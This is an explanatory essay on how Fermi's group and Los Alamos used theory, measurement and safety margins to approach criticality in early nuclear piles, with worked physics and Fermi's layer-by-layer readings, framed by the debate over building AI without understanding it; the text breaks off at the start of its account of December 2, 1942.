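# Theory and safety margin in early nuclear reactors and criticality experiments, and what they show about building AI without understanding it

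## What is in dispute, and what physics does it rest on?

A nuclear reactor sustains a chain reaction, in which neutrons from one splitting atomic nucleus go on to split others. The first artificial reactor, Chicago Pile-1, was a stack of graphite blocks with lumps of uranium inside it. Enrico Fermi and his colleagues assembled it under the stands of a University of Chicago sports field and brought it to a self-sustaining reaction on December 2, 1942. Reed (2020), in *Piles of piles*, counts about 90 piles in six countries between 1939 and the end of 1946, from plain graphite columns with a neutron source inside to the 250-megawatt reactors that made plutonium at Hanford, Washington. Physicists at Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory, ran related trials called criticality experiments, in which they put pieces of enriched uranium or plutonium together to learn how much would sustain a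 reaction. All of these people worked with an incomplete theory and a process that could kill them, which is why people now cite their record when arguing over whether anyone can make a very powerful AI safe without understanding how it works.

One side of that argument holds that a dangerous new technology is safe only if its builders can predict how it will behave beyond the range they have tried. A chain reaction dies out in a pile slightly below a certain size, but in one slightly above that size it grows until something stops it. Even a hundred uneventful trials with small piles are therefore no guide to what a large one will do unless a theory connects the two. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take this view in *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Chicago Pile-1 had no containment building and few of the other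 safeguards a modern inspector would ask for. They credit its safe operation to Fermi having worked out the rules in advance, though they grant that he could have been wrong.

The other side holds that measurement, margins and correction can make up for an incomplete theory. Builders seldom have a complete one, but they can use instruments, take small steps, leave spare capacity to absorb their own errors, and undo a step that goes badly. This side can cite Los Alamos, where nobody knew at the start of the bomb project how many neutrons a fission in plutonium releases, as Hutchinson, Alwin and colleagues (2021) recount in *Criticality Experiments with Fast 25 and 49 Metal and Hydride Systems*. Robert Serber, the theorist who wrote the laboratory's introductory primer, called the calculated critical masses "still quite uncertain" and expected the final values to come from "actual test". People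 who hold this position can still value theory. The two sides disagree about whether to go on carefully with good instruments or stop when the theory runs out.

### What "understanding" can mean

Much of the dispute is over the word "understanding", which has three meanings in this history. It can mean knowing the governing law. *Enrico Fermi and the Physics and Engineering of a nuclear pile* (Esposito and Pisanti, 2008) reports that by 1934 the physicist Leo Szilard had the idea that a process which emits more neutrons than it absorbs could release energy on a large scale, although the material he proposed, beryllium, turned out not to work. Understanding can also mean knowing the constants in the law. Reed relates that in January 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe concluded from a faulty experiment that graphite captures too many neutrons to be useful, and the German program turned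 to heavy water, which was hard to get. Finally, it can mean knowing every process that matters. The designers of Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test of 1954, allowed for the reactions of the lithium-6 in its fuel but assumed the lithium-7 was inert, and the explosion was far larger than they had predicted. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves bring up this example.

A person can have one of these kinds of knowledge without the others, and measurement fills some gaps better than others. Someone who knows the law knows which constants to measure, and can measure them again if a result looks odd. Someone with poor values for the constants can still build a small version of the whole assembly and measure that, because its behavior reflects the combined effect of all the constants, including those nobody has measured. Even an unknown process will affect the result if it already operates at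 the scale of the trial. But a small trial can't reveal unknown processes that begin only at higher power or after longer running, and nobody has a reason to look for them.

### Fission, capture and the need for a moderator

Fission is the splitting of a heavy nucleus. When a neutron strikes a uranium-235 nucleus, the nucleus can break into two fragments whose combined mass is less than that of the original. The difference is released as energy, millions of times as much as a chemical reaction yields. Fission also releases two or three neutrons, 2.42 on average according to *Nuclear Physics and Reactor Theory*, a US Department of Energy (DOE) training text. If at least one of them splits another nucleus, and a neutron from that fission splits another, there is a chain reaction.

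Other things can happen to a neutron first. It can scatter, bouncing off a nucleus and losing some of its energy. A nucleus can capture it, absorbing it without splitting, which removes it from the chain reaction. Or it can leave the assembly. Physicists express the odds of scattering, capture and fission as cross sections. A cross section is the effective target area that one nucleus presents to a passing neutron for a particular reaction, measured in barns (10⁻²⁴ square centimeters). This area has little to do with the nucleus's physical size. The same nucleus has a separate cross section for each reaction, and all of them change with the neutron's speed.

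That dependence on speed made it possible to build a reactor with natural uranium, which is only about 0.7% uranium-235. The remaining 99.3% is uranium-238, which mostly captures neutrons without splitting. Fission neutrons start out at about 20 million meters per second, and while they are fast or only partly slowed, they have a poor chance of hitting a uranium-235 nucleus before a uranium-238 nucleus captures them. At a couple of thousand meters per second, their chances are much better. For slow neutrons, DOE gives uranium-235 a fission cross section of 582 barns and uranium-238 an absorption cross section of 2.71 barns.

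In a thousand atoms of natural uranium, seven are uranium-235. For slow neutrons, those seven have a total cross-section of 7 × 582, or about 4,070 barns, for fission, and about 780 barns for absorption without fission. The other 993 atoms are uranium-238, with a total cross-section of 993 × 2.71, or about 2,690 barns, for capture. So of every 100 slow neutrons that the uranium absorbs, about 54 cause a fission, and at 2.42 neutrons each those fissions yield about 131 new ones. The surplus of about 31 neutrons has to cover every other loss in the pile.

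This is the reason for using a moderator, a material that slows neutrons through collisions with its nuclei. Reed remarks that slowing the neutrons is in effect the same as enriching the uranium. A good moderator absorbs few neutrons and has light nuclei, because a neutron loses more energy to a light nucleus than to a heavy one. Hydrogen has the lightest nucleus, so the obvious plan was to spread uranium powder through water, but measurements showed that hydrogen absorbs too many slow neutrons. Graphite needs more collisions to slow a neutron, but Esposito and Pisanti describe how experiments with graphite columns showed that its absorption was small enough. Heavy water, in which a heavier form of hydrogen replaces the ordinary kind, also works.

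Uranium-238 captures neutrons very strongly in narrow bands of energy, called resonances, between roughly 6 and 200 electronvolts. This range is far below the energy of a fresh fission neutron and well above that of a slow one, so every neutron has to cross it while slowing down. To reduce the captures, Fermi and Szilard gathered the uranium into lumps and spaced them in a regular lattice through the graphite. A neutron then leaves its lump while still fast, does most of its slowing in graphite, where there is no uranium-238 to capture it, and meets uranium again only when it is slow.

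### The multiplication factor

Physicists describe a chain reaction by its multiplication factor, k, which is the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the generation before. An assembly is subcritical when k is below one, critical when k equals one, and supercritical when k is above one. In a critical assembly, the chain reaction just sustains itself. The everyday sense of "critical" is misleading here, because a power reactor is critical whenever it is running steadily.

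There are two versions of k, and the difference matters for nearly everything in the early history. K-infinity is the value for an imaginary lattice that goes on forever, so that no neutron can escape from it. It depends on the materials and their arrangement and on nothing else. K-effective is the value for the real object, with edges. Hayes (2017), in *Applications of Nuclear Physics*, writes it as a product:

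k-effective = η × f × p × ε × P

Here η is the number of new neutrons for each one the fuel absorbs (the 1.31 in the sum above, for natural uranium), f is the share of slow neutrons absorbed by the fuel rather than by the graphite or an impurity, p is the share of neutrons that slow down without being captured, and ε accounts for the small gain from fast neutrons that split uranium-238. The product of these four is k-infinity. P is the fraction of neutrons that do not leak out, which Hayes splits into one factor for fast neutrons and one for slow.

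DOE follows a thousand neutrons through one generation in a critical reactor with richer fuel than Fermi had. Fast fission raises the number to 1,040. Of these, 140 leak out before slowing down, uranium-238 captures 180 as they slow, another 100 leak out after slowing, and materials other than fuel absorb 125. The fuel absorbs the remaining 495, and the resulting fissions produce 1,000 new neutrons, so k-effective is exactly one. Without leakage, the same materials would have a k-infinity of about 1.34.

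Natural uranium in graphite has a much smaller margin. In the summer and fall of 1941, Fermi's group at Columbia University built test lattices whose k-infinity was below one, mainly because of impurities in the graphite, so a pile of those materials could not have sustained a reaction at any size. Esposito and Pisanti report that the group first reached 1.04 in August 1942, using very pure uranium oxide. At that value, a real pile becomes critical only if P is at least 1/1.04, which means that no more than about one neutron in 26 leaks out. A larger pile loses a smaller share of its neutrons because volume grows faster than surface area. Fermi also wanted the pile to be nearly spherical, because a sphere has the least surface area for its volume.

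Small differences in k compound. If N₀ neutrons start the first generation, then after n generations there are N₀ × kⁿ. Start with 1,000 neutrons and wait 100 generations. At k = 0.99 some 366 remain. At k = 1.00 there are still 1,000. At k = 1.01 there are 2,705. After 1,000 generations the gap is absurd: at 0.99 the population has died out, and at 1.01 it stands at about 21 million. Nothing about the bricks has changed in kind between the two cases, and a person looking at the two piles could not tell them apart. (How long a generation lasts on the clock is another matter, and depends heavily on delayed neutrons, the small share that emerge seconds to a minute or so after fission.)

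### A steady source below the critical point

The formula N₀ × kⁿ describes a single burst of neutrons with no source adding more. Experimenters usually worked instead with a subcritical assembly containing a steady neutron source, often a mixture of radium and beryllium. The number of neutrons in such an assembly settles at a level that is a measure of how close the assembly is to critical.

The reason takes only a little arithmetic. DOE's *Reactor Theory (Reactor Operations)* (1993) starts with 100 neutrons in an assembly with k = 0.6. They produce 60 in the next generation, those produce 36, then 22, 13, 8, and by the eleventh generation none are left. Now let the source put in a fresh 100 every generation. The new neutrons join the dwindling descendants of all the earlier batches, and the total goes 100, 160, 196, 218, 231 and so on up to 250, where it stays. With S source neutrons per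 generation the total is

S × (1 + k + k² + k³ + …) = S / (1 − k)

for any k below one. The same result follows from a balance. At a steady level N, each generation consists of kN neutrons from fission plus S from the source, so N = kN + S, and therefore N = S/(1 − k).

The factor 1/(1 − k) is the subcritical multiplication. It is 10 at k = 0.9, 100 at 0.99, and 1,000 at 0.999. Groh (2004), in *Supplement to Chapter 9 of Reactor Physics Fundamentals*, treats the assembly as an amplifier of the source, and this factor is its gain. At k = 1 the sum has no limit, and the neutron population grows by S every generation. Above k = 1 the population grows exponentially, with or without a source.

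This is useful in a laboratory because the experimenter doesn't need to know any cross sections. Halving the distance to critical makes the counter read about twice as much. In a worked example in the DOE handbook, moving a shut-down reactor half of the remaining way raises the reading from 42 to 83 counts per second. If adding fuel doubles the count, the experimenter therefore has good reason to expect that another addition with the same effect on k would bring the assembly to critical. That expectation rests on the law. Without the series above, no one could predict the effect of the next addition from a doubled count.

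The method also requires a longer wait as the assembly gets closer to critical. An assembly at k = 0.9 comes within 1% of its final level in about 44 generations. At 0.99 it takes about 460, and at 0.999 about 4,600. Reading the counter too early gives a figure that is too low, which makes the assembly seem further from critical than it is. Under the startup procedures for many reactors, operators therefore add reactivity in increments and wait between them. DOE gives one to two minutes as the typical time to settle.

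Hutchinson and colleagues tested how well the method worked with poor data. They used wartime counts on bare spheres of enriched uranium, none large enough to become critical, and calculated the critical mass of pure uranium-235 that each set of counts implied. Estimates from the small spheres vary widely. Those that include the larger spheres, where multiplication was higher, are closer to each other and to the modern value of about 46 kilograms.

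## How did Fermi's group know when the first pile would become critical?

Fermi's group first built small piles that could never become critical, and worked out from each one whether an endless lattice of the same materials would have a k above one. Then, as they stacked the real pile in November 1942, they measured its neutrons every night and extrapolated to the layer at which the chain reaction would sustain itself. Fermi's wartime report on the pile, *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (1952), gives readings from both stages. It stayed secret until late 1951.

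### The four-factor formula

K-infinity is k-effective without the leakage factor, which leaves four factors:

k-infinity = η × f × p × ε

Fermi gives 0.87 as the share of slow neutrons that the uranium absorbs in a lattice of uranium oxide and the best graphite the group had. This share is f, the thermal utilization factor ("thermal" means fully slowed). Of 100 slow neutrons, 87 therefore go into the uranium and 13 are lost, mostly in the graphite. At the modern value of η, 1.31 new neutrons for each one absorbed, the 87 produce about 114 fast neutrons. Fast fission in uranium-238, represented by the factor ε, adds two or three more.

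The last factor, p, is the resonance escape probability, the share of neutrons that slow down without being captured. Fermi measured a k-infinity of 1.039 for this lattice, so every 100 slow neutrons led to about 104 new slow neutrons, which puts p at about 0.9.

A designer can't improve these factors one at a time. More graphite between the lumps gives neutrons more room to slow down away from the uranium, which raises p, but it also absorbs more slow neutrons, which lowers f. The best spacing is somewhere in between, and Reed reports that the group tried lattices of 8 and 12 inches and settled on about 8. The group also sometimes accepted a lower k. Fermi says that metal lumps of seven or eight pounds would have multiplied neutrons better than the six-pound lumps he used, but he had only about six tons of metal, and heavier lumps would have filled less of the pile.

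In principle the group could have measured the four factors separately and multiplied them, and they began to do this at Columbia in 1941. Reed describes how they measured resonance capture using a graphite column that held about 9 kilograms of uranium oxide in a copper sphere, and the absorption of slow neutrons using a similar column. From another column they estimated that a fission releases about 1.7 neutrons. In his report on the finished pile, Fermi assumed 2.2, and the modern value is 2.42.

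Since η is proportional to this number, going from 2.2 to 2.42 would raise a calculated k by 10%. Fermi was looking for a total excess of only about 4%. The group could not tell whether a pile would work by multiplying four numbers known this imprecisely, so it needed a way to measure k as a whole.

### Measuring k in a pile too small to work

Fermi's solution was the exponential pile, a square column of graphite and uranium, much smaller than a reactor, with a neutron source near the bottom. As neutrons spread up the column, many leak out through the sides. The neutron density therefore falls exponentially with height, by the same fraction for every equal step upward.

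How fast the density falls depends on k. If the lattice produces exactly one new neutron for each one it absorbs, the density falls only because neutrons leak through the sides, and one can calculate the rate from the width of the column. The density falls more slowly if the lattice produces more neutrons than it absorbs, because the surplus replaces some of the neutrons that leak out, and faster if it produces fewer.

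Call the width of the column a, and let b be the height over which the density drops to 37% of its starting value (1/e, in the mathematics of exponentials). Then, for k close to one,

k-infinity = 1 + L² × (2π²/a² − 1/b²)

The first term in the brackets is the fall that leakage alone would cause, and the second is the fall that the experimenter observes. L is the migration length, a measure of the distance between where a neutron is released by fission and where it is absorbed. Fermi's group estimated it from the density of the graphite and the proportion of slow neutrons.

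Their pile number 18, for example, was 99 inches square and a little over 10 feet high, with 15 layers of graphite containing uranium oxide alternating with 15 layers of solid graphite. Four radium-beryllium sources sat near the base. Sheets of cadmium, which absorbs slow neutrons, covered the top and sides to stop neutrons from scattering back in off the walls of the room. To detect neutrons, the experimenters placed foils of indium, which becomes radioactive when it absorbs them, at three heights and then measured the foils' activity with Geiger counters.

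After they had subtracted the neutrons that uranium emits on its own, the lowest foil gave 33,494 counts per minute and the highest, 126 centimeters above it, gave 4,443. Small corrections for how close the foils were to the source and the top of the pile changed these to 34,161 and 4,587, so the neutron density had fallen by a factor of 7.4. It would have fallen by a factor of 8.8 in a column of the same width with a k-infinity of exactly one. A fit to all three heights gave a b of 62.7 centimeters. With an effective width of 256.9 centimeters and an L² of 712 square centimeters, the formula gives a k-infinity of 1.032.

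This method suited people who had only rough values for the nuclear constants. Whether k is above or below one depends only on the sign of the expression in brackets, which contains just two measurable lengths. L only scales the excess, so an error of 10% in L² would have moved Fermi's 1.032 to 1.029 or 1.035, but not below one. The number of neutrons per fission does not appear in the formula. The method's weak point is its sensitivity to b. For pile 18 the excess of 0.032 is the difference between 0.213 and 0.181, so an error of only 1% in b would have shifted k by 0.0036.

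### Twenty-nine test piles

After the disappointing trials of 1941, the group built a numbered series of exponential piles, the first two at Columbia and the rest in Chicago. The numbers run to 29, although Reed could find no record of numbers 4 and 12, and number 28 was a copy of number 27 in another room. His survey of their reports gives this progress:

| Date of report | Pile | Uranium | Measured k-infinity |
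|---|---|---|---|
| March 1942 | 1 | Oxide in iron cans | 0.87 |
| March–April 1942 | 2 | Pressed lumps of oxide, heated to drive off moisture | 0.918 |
| June–July 1942 | 9 | Much purer oxide | Just above 1 |
| About August 1942 | 10 | Uranium dioxide instead of the earlier oxide | 1.014 |
| October 1942 | 21 | Four layers of uranium metal among the oxide | 1.035 |
| November 1942 | 22 and 23 | The same idea with heavier lumps of metal | 1.039 |

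During these months, the group changed the pile's materials but hardly changed its theory. They believed that the iron cans and the impurities in the oxide of the first pile each lowered k by a few percent, and they removed these losses one after another. They also used the test piles to measure how design changes would affect k. When Eugene Wigner, who led the theorists, wanted to know whether water could cool a large reactor, they put paraffin inside the lumps as a stand-in for the water's hydrogen and found that k dropped by 1.9%. Liquid bismuth, another possible coolant, would have lowered k by only 0.2 or 0.3%.

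Sources disagree about when k first passed one. Esposito and Pisanti date it to August 1942, with a k of 1.04, which is higher than any value Reed lists before November. Samuel Allison, a physicist who had run his own pile experiments in Chicago, put it earlier. In *Chicago Pile-1*, a collection of veterans' recollections from the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, he says the group was already sure by May 1942 that a larger amount of the same materials would work. Reed's dates are probably the most reliable, at least for Fermi's piles, because they come from the group's own reports of the time.

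The group went ahead before it had a comfortable value. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *The First Reactor* (1982), the group had learned enough from the test piles by July 1942 to choose a design for a full-size pile, and Walter Zinn, one of the two physicists in charge of construction, designed the dies for pressing the oxide into lumps and had them made. Making the dies committed the group to the design, because the whole structure depended on the size and shape of the lumps.

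It was also a gamble on better materials. For a bare sphere, the critical radius is approximately

R = π × L / √(k-infinity − 1)

With a k-infinity of 1.014 and an L² of about 700 square centimeters, the critical radius comes to 7 meters. The pile the group finally built had an effective radius of about 3.55 meters, so at 1.014 they would have needed nearly eight times the volume of uranium and graphite. Because k-infinity exceeds one by so little, raising it by a few percent greatly reduces the size of the pile needed.

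### The forecast for Chicago Pile-1

The real pile contained three main kinds of lattice, and the group tested each of them in an exponential pile first. Pile 18, with uranium oxide in graphite from the Speer Carbon Company, gave a k-infinity of 1.03. Pile 27 used the same oxide with purer graphite from the National Carbon Company, and gave 1.04. Pile 29, with uranium metal, gave 1.07.

The group didn't have enough metal to fill a test column, so they replaced four of the layers in an oxide column with layers containing metal and compared the results with those from the all-oxide column. The neutron density between a foil below these layers and one above them fell by a factor of 7.02 without the metal and 6.22 with it. They knew how much of the fall the oxide layers accounted for, so they could calculate the metal's contribution. Reed gives a reproduction factor of about 1.09 for this pile,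 but the calculation in Fermi's report gives 1.07, as does Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official American account of the bomb project.

Fermi put the best materials near the center, where the neutron density is highest, so a good lump there affects many more neutrons than it would at the edge. Only 2,060 of the pile's 19,480 lumps were metal, but Fermi calculated that they had about 39% of the weight in the average for the whole pile.

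Smyth explains that forecasting the size at which this mixture would become critical required correct values of k from the exponential piles, a correct average over the different lattices, and a correct step from k-infinity to k-effective. The group allowed for errors by planning a bigger pile than they expected to need, a sphere 26 feet across with about 75 layers of brick. They also built it inside a tent of rubberized balloon cloth. If the finished sphere had still been subcritical, they could have sealed the tent and pumped out the air, which absorbs some neutrons.

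### Counting down by layers

Once construction began, the group could measure the pile itself and no longer had to rely on the forecast. A neutron counter in a slot about 43 inches above the floor gave frequent readings and could set off an alarm. Every night they also left an indium foil as close as possible to the center of the structure and measured its activity the next morning. They didn't need a radium-beryllium source, because uranium emits a few neutrons spontaneously and the pile contained tons of it.

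The activity of the foil, A, rises faster and faster as layers are added, and in theory it becomes infinite at the critical point. Smyth calls a graph of A against the number of layers dramatic but less useful. A steepening curve does not show where it will become vertical. Fermi needed a quantity that would fall to zero at the critical point, so that he could extend a straight line through the last few readings and see where it met the axis.

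The reciprocal, 1/A, does fall to zero, but it also changes for a reason unrelated to k, the growth of the pile itself. In a spherical lattice with a k-infinity of exactly one, each absorbed neutron produces one new neutron, so a family of neutrons dies out only when one of them leaks from the surface. A random walk takes, on average, four times as long to leave a sphere twice as wide. The neutron density at the center of this lattice is therefore proportional to the square of the radius, and R²/A stays constant as the pile grows.

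In a lattice with a k-infinity above one, the neutrons also multiply on their way out. A then grows faster than R², so R²/A falls until it reaches zero at the critical size. If k-infinity is below one, the activity levels off as the pile grows and R²/A keeps rising. The graph therefore shows whether the pile can become critical and, if so, at what size.

The half-built pile was a sphere with its top missing. Fermi wrote that calculating its exact effective radius would be "a major mathematical task", and he avoided it. For each stage he drew the flattened ellipsoid that best matched the shape of the pile, and used the radius of the sphere equivalent to that ellipsoid. These are his readings:

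| Layers | Foil activity A (counts per minute) | Effective radius R (cm) | R²/A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 42 | 128 | 390 |
| 19 | 78 | 158 | 320 |
| 23 | 119 | 187 | 294 |
| 25 | 148 | 200 | 270 |
| 29 | 221 | 225 | 229 |
| 33 | 345 | 248 | 178 |
| 36 | 470 | 265 | 149 |
| 41 | 850 | 288 | 98 |
| 45 | 1,360 | 308 | 70 |
| 47 | 1,940 | 317 | 52 |
| 51 | 4,400 | 332 | 25 |
| 54 | 12,400 | 344 | 9.5 |
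| 57 | No limit | 356 | – |

The drop from 390 to 320 between the first two readings was already a sign that the average k-infinity was above one. From layer 51 to layer 54, the last column falls by 15.5, or about 5.2 per layer. At that rate, the remaining 9.5 takes 1.8 more layers, so the line reaches zero at layer 55.8. Fermi concluded that the pile would become critical at about the 56th layer.

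The readings don't lie on a perfectly straight line, and extrapolating from earlier ones gives a lower critical layer. A line through the readings at layers 25 and 29 reaches zero just above layer 51, while one through layers 47 and 51 reaches it between 54 and 55. The error in the early estimates was on the safe side, since it would have made the group careful too soon. It arose because the pile had the best uranium in the middle and poorer material above it. If the best uranium had been in the upper layers, extrapolating from the early readings would have given a critical layer that was too high. The remedy in either case is to keep measuring and take smaller steps toward the end, as the group did. Well before the critical layer, they also put strips of cadmium into the pile, which they took out once a day to check how close they were.

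### Which layer was it?

Accounts of the critical layer differ. Herbert Anderson, who ran the night shift, says in the museum's collection that the group expected the pile to become critical at the 51st layer, and that he had agreed with Fermi to stop there and go home. Fermi's table shows that the pile was still subcritical at layers 51 and 54, where the foil gave finite readings of 4,400 and 12,400 counts. Anderson may have been remembering an earlier estimate, because a line through the readings from the middle of construction extrapolates to layer 51. In 1942 he helped write the appendix on construction in Fermi's report, which gives the 57th layer as the one at which the pile reached the chain-reacting condition.

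The figures of 56 and 57 layers are consistent, because the extrapolated line reached zero at about layer 56 and the group went on to lay a 57th, about one layer past the critical size. Reed adds that this last layer was graphite without uranium. With all the cadmium out, k-effective was about 1.0006, less than a tenth of a percent above the critical point. The group knew this before they removed the last strip of cadmium on December 2.

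### How far off the forecast was

Fermi could also check the results from his exponential test piles by calculating k-infinity from the size of the finished pile. The finished pile had an effective radius of 355 centimeters, and a lattice that becomes critical at this size must have an average k-infinity of about 1.054. The values from the test piles, averaged over the real arrangement, were lower by 0.003 or 0.004. Fermi doesn't explain the difference, but an error of 1% in the measured fall of the neutron density would have been enough to cause it.

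The critical size depends on how far k exceeds one, so even an error of a third of a percent in k matters. The averaged values from the test piles correspond to a critical radius of about 367 centimeters, while the real one was 355. That is a difference of about 10% in volume.

Smyth reports that the pile became critical at only three quarters of the height needed "according to the most cautious estimates", which fits the 57 layers built out of 75 planned. He attributes this to both the generous design and the low values of k. Judging by Fermi's figures, the generous design mattered more. The planned sphere had a radius of 396 centimeters, about 40 more than the pile turned out to need, and the error in k accounts for only about 12 of those 40. The comparison is rough because the group would have cut the sphere off slightly at the sides. Most of the unbuilt quarter was an empirical margin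 that Fermi had deliberately added in case his numbers were too optimistic.

But this margin only guarded against the pile failing to start. Assuming a low k is cautious for that purpose, because it means ordering extra graphite, but the cautious assumption for avoiding unexpected criticality is a high k. The exponential piles gave values of k that were too low, so the error was in the dangerous direction. Near the end, each layer added about 4 centimeters to the effective radius, so a crew that relied on those values and took no readings would have passed the critical point about three layers before they expected to. At the size where they expected k-effective to be exactly one, it would have been about 1.003 or 1.004.

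### What was theory and what was measurement?

The forecast from the test piles and the countdown both combined theory and measurement, but the forecast depended more heavily on theory. Fermi had to calculate k-infinity from a fall in neutron density, average the result over a complicated structure, and convert that into a critical size, and an error in any step would affect the answer. The forecast was good enough for ordering materials and deciding that the project was worth pursuing, but its estimate of when to stop stacking bricks was off by about three layers.

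The countdown needed much less theory, but it did need some. A crew with a counter and no theory would have seen the activity rise from 42 to 12,400 without knowing what the next layer would do. Fermi knew that the activity would have no limit at the critical point, so he plotted R²/A, which would fall to zero there. To use this plot, he did not need to know the number of neutrons per fission, the cross sections, or even k-infinity. His rough ellipsoids also did little harm. If every effective radius had been 10% too large, every value of R²/A would have been 21% too high, but the line would still have met the axis in the same place.

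The countdown supports part of each side's case in the AI dispute. Fermi's theory was right about the form of the law but slightly wrong about the number, which he corrected from the readings before the pile reached the critical point. He could do this because he already knew what kind of event he was approaching and which signal would warn of it, and because the warning appeared early. R²/A was already falling at layer 19, when the pile was a third of its final height and far from critical.

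### The method today

Hutchinson and colleagues at Los Alamos credit Fermi with establishing the approach-to-critical method at Chicago Pile-1. They write that experimenters still use a similar method at the National Criticality Experiments Research Center in Nevada. The modern version leaves out the R². The experimenters measure a count rate with only the neutron source present, then again after each addition of fissile material. Each later rate divided by the first is the subcritical multiplication, M. They plot 1/M against the mass of fuel, or against the thickness of the reflector (a surrounding layer that sends escaping neutrons back), and extrapolate to where 1/M reaches zero.

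The ratio of the counts equals the multiplication only if nothing else that affects the counts has changed. Hutchinson and colleagues list three such things: the strength of the source, the angle the detector covers as seen from the assembly, and the detector's efficiency. If a new piece of material shields the detector, for example, the count comes out too low and the assembly seems further from critical than it is. Experimenters therefore try to keep all three constant while they change the fuel or the reflector. Fermi couldn't do that with a pile that grew by several layers a day and supplied its own source neutrons, so he needed the R².

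## What kept the first pile controllable, and what if the theory had been wrong?

Once a pile is past the critical point, the danger depends on how fast its neutrons multiply. A neutron in Chicago Pile-1 lasted about a thousandth of a second before something absorbed it. If every new neutron had appeared at the instant of fission, the pile would have gone through about a thousand generations a second, and a tiny excess of k over one would have compounded quickly. But a few of the neutrons from fission appear late, which slowed the pile enough for one man to control it by sliding a rod in and out.

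### Delayed neutrons

More than 99% of fission neutrons, called prompt neutrons, come out at once. The rest, called delayed neutrons, come from certain fission fragments that release a neutron only after an ordinary radioactive decay, so the delay is the time the fragment takes to decay.

Richard Roberts and his colleagues at the Carnegie Institution of Washington found delayed neutrons in early 1939, within weeks of hearing about fission. They wanted to know whether fission released any neutrons. A few extra neutrons were hard to detect while a beam was firing others at the uranium, so they switched off the beam and looked for neutrons afterward. Roberts recalled, in a passage quoted in the memoir *Richard Brooke Roberts*, that on a beach holiday that March he and his brother Walter discussed how to build a pile and concluded that the delay "gave ample time for control". Walter wrote up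 patent applications for the pile and its controls, but RCA was not interested. Other physicists picked up the discovery quickly, and Szilard and Zinn (1939) cited the Carnegie group's paper in a letter dated March 16.

Delayed neutrons had been public knowledge for more than three years when the pile ran, but the share of neutrons that were delayed was less certain. Early measurements put it at about 1%, and Smyth writes that the Chicago laboratory decided to repeat them because control depended on the answer. Arthur Snell and two colleagues reported in May 1942 that they had surrounded a neutron counter with 106 pounds of uranium oxide and bombarded the oxide with neutrons from the university's cyclotron. Then they shut off the cyclotron and filmed the counter's dials next to a stopwatch. After about forty runs they could distinguish four groups of delayed neutrons, with half-lives of 57,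 24, 7 and 2.5 seconds.

Wartime measurements put the total share of delayed neutrons at 1.0%, give or take 0.2. The modern value for uranium-235 is about 0.65%, outside that range. The error was in the dangerous direction, since it made a chain reaction look slower and easier to control than it is. Los Alamos physicists were still measuring the periods and yields of delayed neutrons fifteen years later, as *Delayed Neutrons from Fissionable Isotopes of Uranium, Plutonium, and Thorium* (Keepin, Wimett and Zeigler, 1957) describes.

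### How fast a supercritical pile grows

Suppose first that there are no delayed neutrons. If a neutron lasts for a time ℓ on average, then in that time a population of n neutrons becomes kn. The rate of growth is therefore

dn/dt = (k − 1) × n / ℓ

and the population grows exponentially, by a factor of e (about 2.72) in every interval T = ℓ/(k − 1). Engineers call T the reactor period, and the doubling time is 0.69 of it. At Chicago Pile-1's k-effective of 1.0006 and an ℓ of one millisecond, the period is 1.7 seconds and the doubling time 1.2 seconds.

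A fraction β of the neutrons, 0.0065, is delayed. These neutrons come in groups with different half-lives, but they can be treated here as a single average group with a decay constant λ of 0.08 per second, which gives an average wait of 12.5 seconds. Averaged over all neutrons, prompt and delayed, the wait is 0.0065 × 12.5, or about 0.08 seconds, so a generation takes about eighty times as long as it would if every neutron were prompt.

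For a more exact answer, one also has to count the fragments that have not yet released their neutron. Call their number C:

dn/dt = [k(1 − β) − 1] × n / ℓ + λC

dC/dt = kβn / ℓ − λC

The first equation adds up the neutrons from prompt fission and from decaying fragments. In the second, fission creates new fragments and decay uses them up. If n and C both grow with a period T, the two equations combine into

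k − 1 = ℓ/T + kβ / (1 + λT)

At k = 1.0006, the calculated period is 125 seconds and the doubling time is 87 seconds. This agrees well with Fermi's observations. He gives the doubling time with all the cadmium out as roughly a minute, and elsewhere gives the "relaxation time", another name for the period, as about two minutes.

The pile responded even more slowly close to critical. With one of the control strips a centimeter out from the critical position, Fermi found a relaxation time of about four hours. By the formula, that centimeter changed k by about six millionths. To hold the power steady, an operator only had to move the strip a centimeter or two now and then, mostly to compensate for changes in atmospheric pressure.

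### Prompt critical

The delayed neutrons slow the reaction only while it needs them. As long as k(1 − β) is below one, the prompt neutrons alone would die out, and the pile has to wait for the fragments to decay. At a k of about 1.0065, the prompt neutrons can sustain the reaction by themselves. This is prompt critical. The formula gives these doubling times for a pile like Fermi's:

| k-effective | Doubling time with delayed neutrons | Doubling time without them |
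|---|---|---|
| 1.0006 | 87 seconds | 1.2 seconds |
| 1.002 | 20 seconds | 0.35 seconds |
| 1.004 | 6 seconds | 0.17 seconds |
| 1.0065 (prompt critical) | 1 second | 0.11 seconds |
| 1.01 | 0.2 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
| 1.02 | 0.05 seconds | 0.03 seconds |

The real pile would have been somewhat faster than the third row suggests, because the shorter-lived groups matter more as growth speeds up.

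Graphite makes going past prompt critical less abrupt, because neutrons take a long time to slow down and diffuse through it. In nearly pure fissile metal, a neutron lasts only about a hundred-millionth of a second, and at k = 1.01 the population would double in about two microseconds. The wartime Los Alamos report *Controlled Production of an Explosive Nuclear Chain Reaction* notes that all the reactors built up to then were easy to control because they relied partly on delayed neutrons. Physicists first went past prompt critical on purpose in 1945. Malenfant's *Experiments with the Dragon Machine* reconstructs those trials from incomplete records.

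The error in the delayed share could have mattered for a larger pile. According to Smyth, a typical pile would be easy to control if its k was only 1.01 with every control rod out and each rod changed k by 0.002. With a delayed share of 1.0%, prompt critical would be at a k of 1.0101, so this pile would stay just below it. With the true share, the pile would be well past prompt critical, and its power would double five times a second. Smyth's rule left no margin, although an operator who pulled the rods one at a time would have noticed the growth long before the last one was out.

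### December 2, 1942

The U.S. Department of Energy bases its hour-by-hour account on interviews with more than a dozen people who were there and on the recorder's trace of neutron intensity. Fermi stood on a balcony with the instruments. George Weil, a young physicist, stood alone on the floor of the court and worked the last control rod by hand.

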